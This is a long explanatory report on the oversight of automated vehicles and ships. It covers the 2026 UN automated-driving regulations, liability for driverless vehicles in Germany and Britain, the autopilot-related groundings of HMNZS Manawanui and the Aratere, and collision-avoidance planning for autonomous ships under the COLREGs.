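On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted two rules that cover automated driving far more widely, from cars to buses and lorries. Their technical requirements are largely the same, but there are two rules because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, in which countries recognise each other's approvals of vehicle types. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the number given in a later request catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs) comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties, including those three and the European Union, voted for the global rule, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

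Neither rule took effect at once. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. The treaty procedure takes longer than the month or so that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported. The global rule has no legal force until a country writes it into its own law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

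#### Who may take over, and when

*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the software company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules divide automated driving features into two types. ADSF-1 features need a "fallback user", a person ready to resume driving on request, and ADSF-2 features do not. If the fallback user is missing or fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a term close in meaning to "minimal risk condition".

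The UN rules require a fallback user to be inside the vehicle. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary that compares laws and standards, notes that this rules out a remote fallback user, which SAE International's scheme allows. The difference could matter for robotaxis, because a company cannot satisfy the UN rules by having someone in an office take over whenever the car reaches a limit. If nobody on board can take over, the vehicle has to reach a safe stop without help.

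According to the same glossary, the fallback user must be correctly seated, able to drive, and touching the steering control before the system finishes switching off. The regulation also deals with whether the person is looking at "the driving task relevant area", which proposed guidance catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs defines as the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. Depending on the situation, one glance at one zone may be enough, or the person may need to have looked at several.

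These checks guard against mode confusion, since a person cannot take control by accidentally pressing a button. They are weaker evidence that the person understands what is happening on the road. A driver in the Volvo experiment could have passed all of them and still expected the car to steer. Any check also takes time, which an urgent takeover may not allow. The drafters have listed deactivation among the provisions to amend or improve.

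#### Where the vehicle stops

The new rules leave the choice of stopping place fairly open. SAE International's proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), requires both types of feature to aim to stop in a safe, lawful place after leaving their operational design domain. An earlier draft had suggested that a lower standard might be enough for one type.

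SAE International's comments in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) identify a gap in the reporting requirements. Manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition. By SAE's reading, they do not have to report when it reaches one in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place. They also do not have to report a conflict with other traffic on the way there as a failure.

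On that reading, a robotaxi that halts across a junction and blocks a fire engine does not count as failing to reach a mitigated risk condition. The rules separately forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, so the manufacturer could still be in breach. A crash like Cruise's would come to light through collision reports. But if a blackout led to hundreds of bad stops and no collisions, regulators might learn much less about it than they should.

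#### Remote assistance, left for later

The first versions of the UN rules do not cover remote assistance, which is first on the drafters' list of omitted subjects. The working group has another three years to deal with the subjects on that list. Until then, the rules set no specific limits on how many cars one assistant may serve or how long an answer may take, and no specific requirements for what the car should do if the answer is wrong. A manufacturer that relies on assistants would have to justify doing so in its own safety case.

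The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles go further. They define a remote intervention operator, who may request or confirm certain manoeuvres when it is safe, while the vehicle continues to drive itself. This definition sets out what the operator may do, but does not by itself ensure that enough operators are on duty.

The UN's draft guidance on police officers and others who direct traffic does mention remote staff. The vehicle must have some strategy for detecting and following instructions from people directing traffic, and the manufacturer may use remote intervention for this or let the officer drive the vehicle. Waymo's recall over manually controlled junctions suggests how much depends on detection, because a vehicle that does not recognise the officer does not request help.

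WP.29 could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). That would be about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

### Who answers for the decision in Germany and Britain

UN regulations set the requirements a vehicle must meet before it goes on sale, while national law determines who is responsible for what it does on the road. Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. The United Kingdom passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but has not yet brought the full scheme into force.

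| Question | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers while a person sits at the wheel and the system drives? | That person is still legally the driver, but may look away and must take over when prompted or when the need is obvious | The "authorised self-driving entity", a company or person answerable for how the vehicle drives |
| Who deals with problems when nobody is at the wheel? | A "technical supervisor", who must be a human being | A licensed operator, usually a company |
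| Who compensates the injured? | The vehicle's keeper, even without fault, through insurance | The insurer, which can then seek to recover the money |

Under German law, the technical supervisor can approve a manoeuvre or switch the system off, but does not drive and need not watch constantly. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must first put itself in a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and supplies the data needed to judge it, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger someone, and must stop safely if the radio link fails.

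This order removes much of the time pressure that defeats human oversight elsewhere, because the vehicle is already standing still when the person makes a decision. It would have helped less in the American cases. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian while seeking its minimal risk condition, a step for which German law requires no approval. In Austin, the Waymo had already stopped, and the assistant gave a wrong answer about the bus. German law would have required the vehicle to check the resulting manoeuvre for danger, but its sensors might not detect a child hidden behind a bus.

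Naming a human supervisor also gives people someone to blame. The supervisor has legal duties, and one who approves a bad manoeuvre based on poor images could become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". German law reduces this risk by requiring the vehicle's keeper to ensure that the supervisor's duties are carried out, to pay victims regardless of fault, and to insure the supervisor.

British law places more responsibility on companies. The person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge", and generally cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives while the system is on. This protection ends if the vehicle issues a takeover request and the time allowed runs out, so the length of that time affects who is responsible as well as who is driving. *Fallback user* (2023), from Britain's national standards body, BSI, links the time to what the user may be doing, since the user must be able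 to intervene "within a time span appropriate for the defined non-driving related activities". Based on the experimental evidence, a manufacturer that lets people hold a phone should allow them over a second more on average, and considerably more for the slowest.

When nobody is in charge on board, the licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The operator, rather than 70 overworked assistants, would then be responsible for a failure like the one during San Francisco's blackout. The Act also makes it an offence for these companies to give false or misleading safety information, and a senior manager who consented to the offence can be personally liable. Under such a law, Cruise's incomplete reports could have led to charges against individuals.

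In Texas, where the Austin incidents took place, the automated system counts as the vehicle's operator, and the citation generally goes to the owner. The remote assistant who answered "No" would not normally receive one.

None of these laws would give much protection to someone in Rafaela Vasquez's position. The British protection covers users of vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves. Uber's car was a prototype, and Vasquez was in it because nobody had yet shown that it could drive safely without an operator.

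### Safety cases or fixed tests?

Regulation 157 contains several requirements that a vehicle either meets or fails. One concerns a slower car that cuts in ahead. Provided the other car's sideways movement has been visible for long enough, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at the cut-in exceeds

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the last moment to brake at 6 m/s², and the second allows for the system's delay. If the other car is 40 km/h slower, the limit is 1.28 s, or a gap of about 14 m. A vehicle that crashes with a larger gap fails, whatever explanation its manufacturer has.

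The 2026 rules instead require manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system and monitor the vehicles in service. Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single "bright-line performance metric" and says the draft of the global rule sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

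Industry groups welcomed the approach because it leaves room for new technology. Public bodies such as the AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who license American drivers and register vehicles, also preferred performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. The best argument for the approach is that no list of tests can cover every situation an automated vehicle will meet. The cut-in formula covers only one manoeuvre. America's two track tests for false braking leave out guardrails on bends and the shadows of overpasses, the situations truck drivers complain about. A manufacturer that knows the tests can also tune its system to pass them.

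Others want more fixed requirements. Sever, a researcher at the University of Ljubljana, calls for a consistent certification framework and a standardised set of safety tests. The manufacturer writes its own safety case and chooses most of the evidence, and an authority with a small staff may struggle to find what is missing. Under the 1958 agreement, other countries generally have to recognise one authority's approval, so a lenient reviewer could affect all of them. Fixed tests can also reveal a weakness hidden by a broad claim, as the US government's tests of automatic emergency braking did.

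American law requires NHTSA to write its vehicle safety standards in objective terms, so that a manufacturer can certify its own cars and the agency can later check them. A requirement to present a convincing argument is hard to fit into that system.

Much of the dispute is about the benchmark of a competent and careful driver. A British proposal for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would let manufacturers apply the benchmark in different ways, by comparing the vehicle with a model driver or by examining how it behaves. These methods can give different results. In the earlier example, the human driver hits a pedestrian who steps out 18 m ahead, while the machine stops just short. An automated vehicle that also hit the pedestrian would match the model driver, even though a machine can do better. Examining behaviour would reveal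 other faults, such as the Cruise car speeding up towards a woman who was still in its lane. A manufacturer free to choose could use whichever method favoured its vehicle.

The two approaches can be combined, and to some extent they already are. The UN rules provide for tests, in simulation or on the road, to confirm the claims in the safety case, and the assessor can choose scenarios beyond the vehicle's operating limits. China has issued its own safety requirements for Level 3 and 4 vehicles, which *Automated Driving Roles* lists as GB 44721-2026. China's representative told the drafters that these requirements build on the draft global rule but add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A minimum set of public tests would keep the worst vehicles off the road, and the safety case could cover situations the tests leave out.

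The case for fixed criteria is strongest where the safety argument relies on a person. A regulator can measure how many ordinary drivers take over in time, or how long remote assistants take to respond when vehicles across a city request help at once, whereas nobody can list every hazard on the road. Manufacturers also have a reason to be optimistic about people, because a vehicle is cheaper to build if its design can assume that the driver will cope. The UN's draft guidance is inconsistent about the statistical basis for user tests. One passage says that these tests should not be limited to engineers and encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants statistically. In the passage on testing the fallback response, the drafters removed the references to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

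## HMNZS Manawanui, 2024: a crew that did not know the autopilot was on

Road vehicle rules mostly assume that the vehicle will respond when a person intervenes. On the evening of 5 October 2024, the officers of HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy survey ship, spent three minutes trying to turn away from a reef off Samoa and then trying to stop. Their steering orders had no effect because the crew had left the autopilot on, and it held the ship on course for the reef. The ship had no mechanical fault. All 75 people aboard got off safely, and the ship sank the next day.

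The navy published interim findings on 29 November 2024 (New Zealand Defence Force, *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released*, 2024). The final report, the Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*, draws on evidence from 64 witnesses and the ship's voyage data recorder.

### Three minutes to the reef

The ship was mapping uncharted water beside Sinalei Reef ahead of a meeting of Commonwealth leaders. The autopilot held the heading along each survey line. The officer of the watch, who had charge of the ship, took manual control for the last two turns. The second turn put the ship on a heading of 340°, a little west of north, towards the reef.

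| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns to 340° under manual control |
| 18:13:08 (approx.) | The autopilot is on again |
| 18:14:47 | The officer orders a turn to starboard (right), but the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:20 | An alarm from the electronic chart starts; nobody mentions it |
| 18:15:53 | The officer orders a sharper turn and about 75% power |
| 18:15:57 | He reports "no steering to starboard" |
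| 18:16:43 | He orders the thrusters astern (backwards) at 80% power |
| 18:17:00 | Power reaches 100%, still driving the ship forwards |
| 18:17:20 | The captain reaches the bridge |
| 18:17:59 | The ship first hits the reef, at 10.7 knots (20 km/h) |
| 18:19:30 | It comes to rest on the reef, 365 m further on |
| 18:27:40 | The crew switch the autopilot off and regain control |

At about 18:15 the ship was half a nautical mile (0.9 km) from the reef and moving at 6 knots. At that speed it would have reached the reef in five minutes. But it sped up and hit the reef after about three, with roughly three times the energy it had at 6 knots.

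(Reporting the interim findings, Daily Cargo News' *Human error caused Manawanui loss* gave the distance travelled after the first impact as 635 m. That would mean an average of nearly 14 knots for a ship that hit at 10.7 and was slowing down, so the final report's 365 m is much more plausible.)

### Who controlled the thrusters

Manawanui had two main azimuth thrusters, which are propellers on swivelling pods that both drive and steer the ship. Under manual control, which the crew called "in hand", both thrusters followed the controls on the bridge. Under autopilot, the port thruster stayed in line with the ship while the starboard one swivelled to hold the heading. The Court used this difference to work out which mode the ship was in.

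The recording suggests that the autopilot was setting the direction of the thrusters while the officer's controls still set their power. When he ordered full power astern, the thrusters therefore applied full power, but not astern, and the ship accelerated towards the reef.

Switching off the autopilot would have restored full control. A rough estimate suggests that the crew could have avoided most of the impact by doing this even with little more than a minute to go, when the officer ordered the thrusters astern. If the ship gained speed steadily from 6 knots at 18:15:53 until it hit the reef, it accelerated at about 0.02 m/s² and was doing about 8 knots, some 360 m from the reef, when the order came. The same thrust pointed backwards should have slowed the ship at least as quickly as it had sped up, because the drag of the water would have helped. With ten seconds allowed for the thrusters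 to swing round, the ship would have reached the reef at about 4 knots, if it reached it at all.

The recorder shows a clear gap between the angle the officer ordered for the thrusters and their actual angle. The gap was evidence of a problem but not of its cause, because a thruster can fail to respond to an order either when it is under autopilot or when it is broken.

### Why this was not inattention

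Manawanui's officer of the watch was alert and trying to fix the problem, unlike Vasquez, who was looking down in Tempe, and the Volvo drivers who crashed while waiting for the car to act. The officer noticed that the ship was not turning, said so and tried one remedy after another. An attention-monitoring camera would have detected no lapse. But his steering orders had no effect because he did not know the autopilot was on, and his further attempts made the situation worse.

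He and his supervisor concluded that the thruster controls had failed. This was plausible, since a thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand a week earlier. They had also been discussing drills for machinery breakdowns about a minute before the failed turn, which may have put the idea in their minds, though that is a guess.

Their attempts to regain control could not correct the diagnosis. For each order the ship ignored,

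odds of a failure afterwards = odds before × P(ignored | failure) / P(ignored | autopilot on).

Both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds barely changed, although each command that had no effect must have felt like further proof that the thrusters had failed. There was also evidence against thruster failure. Two thrusters rarely fail at the same moment, and a ship that has lost its steering is unlikely to hold a steady heading in a wind of more than 20 knots. This is much easier to recognise in hindsight than it would have been for a crew with a reef ahead.

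The crew thought the thruster controls had failed. For that fault, the ship's instruction cards called for switching from autopilot to manual control and, if that failed, taking all power off the affected thruster. The first step would have fixed the actual problem, that the autopilot was on, even though the crew had misdiagnosed it. The head of the navy said in a statement quoted by DW that "this check did not occur."

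More people on the bridge did not help. The officer told the captain that he had ordered full astern and the ship was not stopping, so she started from his diagnosis. One of the officers who joined them was trained on the thrusters and certified for the ship, but more than ten minutes passed after the captain arrived before someone asked, "do you want to take it out of auto now?"

### The Royal Majesty: 34 hours of a wrong position

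The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty made nearly the opposite mistake in June 1995. Soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading without correcting for wind and current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates. About 34 hours later, the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

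The receiver signalled the change with a brief alarm and small letters on its display. The officers missed both and did not properly check the position against the ship's separate radio navigation system. The error grew by only about half a mile an hour, so the display never showed a sudden jump that might have made them suspicious. Later, when they expected to pass a buoy, an officer assumed that a radar echo in roughly the right place was the buoy.

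Both crews were wrong about what mode a device was in. The Royal Majesty's officers thought everything was working and had no reason to intervene, so theirs was a case of automation complacency as well as mode confusion. They had more than a day to discover the error, and one careful comparison with an independent position could have revealed it. Manawanui's crew knew within about a minute that something was wrong, but had only two more minutes to find the cause. A second source of position would not have helped them, because they could see where they were going.

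The NTSB spread the blame for the Royal Majesty more widely than the New Zealand court later did for Manawanui. It cited the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's training, and the design of the bridge system in its finding of probable cause.

### What the inquiry found

The Court blamed "a series of human errors by Witnesses 2 and 4", as NZ Herald quotes it. Witness 2 was the officer of the watch, and Witness 4 was supervising him. It also listed twelve contributing factors, which made the grounding more likely. Several concern what the navy had done to prepare these people for the job:

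- **Qualification.** Neither the captain nor the supervisor held the navy's certificate for officers who know the ship's systems and handling. The officer of the watch did, but the Court found him ineligible because he had not completed the required courses.
- **Supervision.** The navy had not clearly defined the supervisor's role. The supervisor had not finished the thruster training and did not understand the ship well enough to oversee the officer of the watch.
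- **Planning.** The head of the survey team was doing that job for the first time and lacked the qualifications for it. Despite weeks of notice, her team wrote no survey plan, and nobody had loaded a navigation plan into the electronic chart.
- **Readiness.** The Court found no evidence that the navy had approved the ship for surveying. The ship had reported 20 personnel deficiencies in a crew of 45.

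The crew had also planned to practise responding to machinery failures that morning. According to evidence cited in the New Zealand Defence Force report, they skipped the drill because the reef was too close. Avoiding a drill there was sensible, but they went on surveying beside the reef without having practised.

### A takeover button that did not take over

Three and a half months before Manawanui was lost, another New Zealand crew found that they could not control their ship. The ferry Aratere, with 48 people on board, left Picton on the evening of 21 June 2024. An officer pressed a button on the autopilot, expecting a turn of 3°. But the ship had passed that turning point 36 seconds earlier, so the autopilot began the next programmed turn, of 34°, and steered towards the shore.

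The ferry's crew noticed the turn after 31 seconds and knew that the autopilot was on. The helmsman pressed the button to take over steering and turned the wheel hard to port (left), but nothing happened. An officer tried the same button with the same result. The ferry ran aground less than two minutes after the crew noticed the turn.

The Transport Accident Investigation Commission attributed this to a steering control system that the operator had installed about a month earlier. The system transferred control only if the rudder angles ordered by the wheel and the autopilot were within 2° of each other. Otherwise, the helmsman had to hold the takeover button for five seconds, which nobody on board knew. The old system had transferred control regardless of the angles, and the new one did not show the crew clearly why control had not transferred.

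The rule was meant to prevent the violent turn a ship makes when a wheel set hard over suddenly takes control. But someone taking over in an emergency usually wants a very different rudder angle from the one the autopilot is using, so the rule also blocked a necessary turn.

The bridge also had two small levers that bypassed the autopilot. They worked, but the crew used them too late, about a minute after noticing the turn. Until then, the crew had mostly relied on the button meant for taking over.

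### Crew error or bad design?

There is a good case for blaming Manawanui's crew. The ship worked as its makers intended, the officer had changed modes correctly for the previous two turns, and he would have regained control by following the first step of a written procedure. The Court did not include the design of the steering controls among its twelve contributing factors.

But surveying gave him many chances to forget the switch. Suppose the ship turned every ten minutes, which is roughly how often it turned in the half hour before the grounding. In the 20 hours since the survey began, it would have turned 120 times. If officers forget to change modes once in 1,000 turns, the chance of at least one lapse is

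1 − 0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 11%.

The error rate is invented, and most lapses would be harmless because the officer would notice and switch modes. Still, this mistake will probably happen on a survey ship sooner or later, and the controls should make it easy to recognise. Manawanui's controls responded to the officer's order for power but not for direction. A properly trained officer then spent ten minutes on the bridge without finding the cause, which poor training alone does not easily explain.

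The mode display may still have been clear. Everyone may have overlooked it under stress, and the late arrivals had already heard that the ship would not respond to orders. On balance, the crew's mistakes and the navy's poor preparation explain why the ship was in danger and why nobody followed the procedure, while the division of control explains why an attempt to stop made the ship go faster. Better training would have made the mistake less likely, but changing the controls would also protect the next officer who makes it.

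The two groundings had different legal consequences. KiwiRail, which operated the Aratere, pleaded guilty to safety offences, and a court ordered it to pay NZ$400,000 including costs, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Fines Ferry Operator for Grounding and Lack of Crew Training* (2026). Three naval officers face a court martial over the loss of Manawanui, on charges that include negligently causing or permitting the loss of a ship (Otago Daily Times' *Charges laid over sinking of HMNZS Manawanui*). The captain denies the charges against her, according to her lawyer (Baird Maritime's *Three Royal New Zealand Navy officers to face court martial over Manawanui*). The most serious charge carries up to two years in prison, and the trial had no date when Samoa News published *Naval officers charged over HMNZS Manawanui sinking*.

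Elish's term "moral crumple zone" only partly fits these officers, because they could have regained control with one switch. But the navy shares responsibility for the failings, because it had put them beside a reef without the training it required.

### Safer controls and their new risks

The most direct remedy is to let manual input always take control from the autopilot. With that design, the officer's first attempt to turn Manawanui would have switched off the autopilot more than three minutes before the grounding. But someone leaning on a lever could also switch it off without noticing, and the ship would drift off course while everyone believed the autopilot was steering. This mode confusion would be the reverse of the Manawanui crew's, and near a reef it could be just as dangerous.

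UN Regulation 157 deals with this problem in cars by requiring the system to ignore steering input below a threshold. A ship's autopilot could do the same, and sound an alert whenever control changes. An order for full astern should cancel the autopilot at once, because it is very unlikely to be accidental.

Aratere's manufacturer was more cautious. After another faulty handover on the ferry in July 2025, it changed the system to let control pass when the rudder orders from the wheel and the autopilot were within 15° of each other. In the ferry's 2024 grounding, the autopilot had first ordered 9° of starboard rudder. If it was still ordering that angle, a centred wheel would have been close enough to take over under the new setting, but a wheel turned hard to port would not. The wider limit also allows a larger jolt when control passes. On the Aratere at least, a crew in a hurry still had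 to know about the five-second press.

A second remedy is a display, placed where the officer is already looking, that shows what is controlling each rudder or thruster. This would be in keeping with the 2026 ship code, which requires outputs that operators can understand. A single mode label for the whole ship can be wrong. In the July 2025 incident, the wheel controlled one of the Aratere's rudders while the autopilot still controlled the other, so neither "manual" nor "autopilot" would have been correct. Manawanui's control was also split, between direction and power. People can also stop noticing a sign that is always lit, however large it is.

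The ship could also sound an alarm when its thrusters do not follow an order. If a system on Manawanui had compared the ordered and actual thruster angles and allowed 20 seconds for them to match, an alarm would have sounded at 18:15:07, almost three minutes before impact. The delay is hard to choose because thrusters take time to swing round. A short delay would cause a false alarm on every sharp turn, but a long one would use up time the crew needs. Some of the Aratere's crew had already complained of being overwhelmed by alarms after the new system went in. On Manawanui, the chart alarm sounded for more than two and a half minutes before the grounding, and no one remarked on it. The crew already knew that the ship was not responding, so an alarm with the message "autopilot on, controls disconnected" would have been more useful than another sound.

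Each of these changes also creates a difference between ships. If a navy modified only one ship so that moving a lever cancelled the autopilot, its officers would get used to relying on the lever and then move to ships where it didn't work that way. The operator of the ferry Aratere thought the equipment it was installing was equivalent to what it replaced. The manufacturer's technician gave one of the ferry's masters a five-minute handover, and the master passed it on to colleagues when he could.

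## How an autonomous ship decides to hold course, turn or stop

The autopilots on Manawanui and Aratere held a heading or followed a planned route, and the officers had to deal with other traffic themselves. An autonomous ship's software also has to decide when to leave the route to avoid another ship, and the ship cannot simply brake as a car would.

A 200 m ship that needs 15 times its own length, or 3 km, to stop from 15 knots (28 km/h) takes about 13 minutes to do so. Its deceleration is about 0.01 m/s², some 700 times weaker than the 7 m/s² used for cars in the earlier examples. The ship also loses its steering as it stops, because a rudder works by deflecting the water that flows past it, and that flow weakens as the ship and its propeller slow down.

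Ships also have to be predictable. They have no brake lights, and there are no lanes on the open sea. Each crew uses a shared set of rules to work out what the other ship will do, so a ship that stops unexpectedly to avoid a collision can cause one.

### The collision regulations

The shared rules are the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972, known as the COLREGs. The text in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* contains six rules that matter most here. In plain words:

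- **Rule 5.** Keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight, by hearing and by every other suitable means.
- **Rule 8.** Act in ample time. Make any change of course or speed large enough for the other ship to notice, and avoid a string of small changes. Slow down or stop if necessary to avoid a collision or gain time to think.
- **Rule 15.** When two powered ships are crossing and might collide, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side gives way. If it can, it avoids crossing ahead of the other.
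- **Rule 16.** The ship that gives way acts early and substantially.
- **Rule 17.** The other ship, called the stand-on vessel, keeps its course and speed. It may act once the give-way ship is clearly failing to do its part, and must act once the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone.
- **Rule 19.** In fog, ships that cannot see each other have no stand-on vessel. A ship that hears a fog signal ahead, or cannot avoid coming close to a ship ahead, slows to the lowest speed at which it can still hold its course, and stops if necessary. It need not do so if it has ruled out a collision.

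Some of the other rules are easy to program. Under Rule 13, for example, a ship is overtaking if it approaches from more than 22.5° behind the other ship's beam (the line straight out from its side). But the regulations put no number on "ample time", "substantial" or "safe distance". Rule 8 requires "good seamanship", and Rule 2 requires crews to follow "the ordinary practice of seamen". Rule 2 also allows them to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. A programmer has to turn all this into numbers. A safe distance of one mile would be reasonable in mid-ocean, but in a busy harbour it would keep the ship from moving.

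*Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) points out that the drafters had human seafarers in mind, since no autonomous ships existed in the 1970s. The vague wording lets an experienced officer fit the rule to the situation, and courts can judge afterwards whether the officer did so sensibly. With software, designers have to settle in advance how the rule applies, even in situations they may not have imagined.

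### Will the ships collide?

The basic calculation uses two quantities. Let r be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and v its velocity relative to one's own. If neither ship changes course or speed, the time until they are closest is

t = −(r·v)/|v|²

and the miss distance, which is how far apart they are at that moment, is

|r + v·t|.

Suppose one ship is heading north at 15 knots and another, 3 nautical miles ahead and 3 to starboard, is heading west at the same speed. With east as the first coordinate and north as the second, the second ship's relative position r is (3, 3) and its relative velocity v is (−15, 0) − (0, 15) = (−15, −15). Then r·v is −90 and |v|² is 450, so the time to closest approach t is 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, and the miss distance is zero.

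An officer can reach the same conclusion without arithmetic. Seen from the northbound ship, the other ship stays at a compass bearing of 45° as it approaches. Under Rule 7, crews must treat an unchanging bearing as a sign of collision risk, and if there is any doubt, they must assume the risk exists.

The northbound ship has the other on its starboard side, so it must give way. It is 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) from the point where their tracks cross. If it needs 3 km to stop, it can continue for another 2.6 km, or about 5.5 minutes, before it must begin stopping. A crew planning to stop can therefore use less than half of the 12 minutes, though this is still much longer than the second or two available in most of the road cases.

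Turning is usually better. The table applies the formula to several responses, all made at the start. It assumes that ships turn or slow down instantly, so real distances would differ somewhat.

| Northbound ship | Westbound ship | Miss distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Holds course | Holds course | 0 |
| Turns 10° to starboard | Holds course | 0.4 |
| Turns 30° to starboard | Holds course | 1.1 |
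| Turns 60° to starboard | Holds course | 2.1 |
| Turns 30° to port | Holds course | 1.1 |
| Turns 30° to port | Turns 30° to starboard | 0 |
| Turns 30° to starboard | Turns 30° to starboard | 2.1 |
| Turns 30° to starboard | Halves its speed | 0.3 |

If the northbound ship waits six minutes before turning, the ships are half as far apart, and a given turn by that ship alone produces half the miss distance. A 30° turn then makes the ships miss by about half a mile. Acting early therefore matters a great deal, as Rule 16 implies.

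Turning 30° to port gives the same miss distance as turning 30° to starboard, but it takes the northbound ship across the other's bow, which it should avoid under Rule 15. If the westbound crew then become worried and turn 30° to starboard, the two ships are on a collision course again. If both ships turned to starboard instead, they would pass more than two miles apart. Software that only maximises distance or saves fuel can therefore make a dangerous choice, which is why *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* cautions that modern optimisation methods do not necessarily obey the regulations.

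The last row shows the danger of stopping or slowing just to be safe. The northbound ship has correctly manoeuvred to pass behind the westbound ship. If the westbound ship then slows, it stays in the way, and the miss distance falls from 1.1 miles to 0.3. A stand-on ship that slowed whenever it was unsure would often break Rule 17 and undo the other ship's manoeuvre, but a designer used to cars might well program an autonomous ship to do this.

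The officer of a stand-on ship has to judge whether the ship that ought to give way will do so, a problem similar to one that drivers of assisted cars face. Acting at once may interfere with a manoeuvre the other crew are about to make, but waiting leaves less time to avoid a collision. The regulations allow the stand-on ship to act while the other ship could still avoid a collision on its own, once it is "apparent" that the other ship is not acting. The officer, or the programmer, has to decide when that condition is met.

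### From radar to rudder

An autonomous ship gets its information from radar, cameras and the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio broadcast of each ship's identity, position, course and speed. In a step called fusion, software matches the radar echoes, AIS reports and camera images that belong to the same vessel and combines them to estimate each vessel's position and velocity. A planner then uses these estimates to choose a course and speed.

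Each source has gaps that the others can partly fill. Radar works in the dark and measures distance well, but can miss small boats. AIS gives a ship's name and type, but many small craft do not carry it. It also repeats whatever position the other ship's equipment supplies, so a ship whose satellite receiver had failed like the Royal Majesty's could broadcast a position 17 miles from the true one. Cameras can pick up the lights and shapes that identify a fishing boat or a ship unable to manoeuvre, and Rule 18 requires ordinary powered ships to keep out of the way of both. To comply with Rules 5 and 19, an autonomous ship also needs microphones or people to hear fog signals.

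Small errors in these estimates can change the planner's decision. A 5° error in the westbound ship's estimated course changes the predicted miss distance from zero to about 340 m. A planner that made no allowance for such errors might determine that the ships would pass clear.

*Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (Eriksen, Bitar and Breivik, 2019) divides the planner into three layers. The top layer plans a route and speed that save energy. The middle layer changes that plan to avoid moving vessels while following the regulations. The bottom layer handles short-range emergencies, such as a ship that ignores the rules.

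The two lower layers use model predictive control. The software predicts where the other vessels will go, simulates various manoeuvres and gives each a penalty, for example for passing too close to another vessel, breaking the rules or leaving the planned route. It chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest penalty, carries out only the first part, then repeats the calculation with new sensor data.

In the crossing example, the three layers would work roughly like this:

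1. The top layer has planned to go north at 15 knots, because that route uses the least energy.
2. The middle layer computes a miss distance of zero in 12 minutes and classifies the encounter as a crossing in which its ship gives way.
3. It rejects the port turn because that would cross the other ship's bow, and gives a 10° turn a high cost because the other crew might not notice it. It turns 30° to starboard.
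4. If the westbound ship then turns unexpectedly towards it, and the range becomes too short for the middle layer, the bottom layer looks for an escape.
5. Once the other ship is past and clear, the middle layer returns to the planned route.

A ship that constantly recalculates its course can break Rule 8, which tells crews to avoid a series of small course changes. This happens if every new radar scan shifts the best course by a degree or two and the ship follows each shift. Designers therefore have to penalize changes to the plan enough that the ship makes one clear turn and keeps to it.

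Eriksen and colleagues tested the system in three simulated scenarios, some with several rules in force at once and vessels that ignored them. It avoided a collision in all three. This shows the design can work, but three scenarios are too few to estimate how often it would fail; the Munich group simulated 400,000 encounters for its car. The system also covers only Rule 8 and Rules 13 to 17, which leaves out the rules for fog and for vessels with special priority.

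*A COLREGs-Compliant Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels* (Bergman, Ljungqvist and colleagues, 2020) presents a two-step planner for large ships. The planner first searches a library of precomputed manoeuvres, tracking which kind of encounter the ship is in with each nearby vessel. It then refines the best result but cannot change the kind of encounter, so a plan to pass behind another vessel does not become one that crosses its bow.

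Keeping the classification fixed also avoids one of the faults in Uber's software, which discarded its record of Herzberg's movements each time it relabelled her. Rule 13 similarly requires an overtaking vessel to keep clear until it is well past the other, even if the angle between them changes so that the encounter looks like a crossing.

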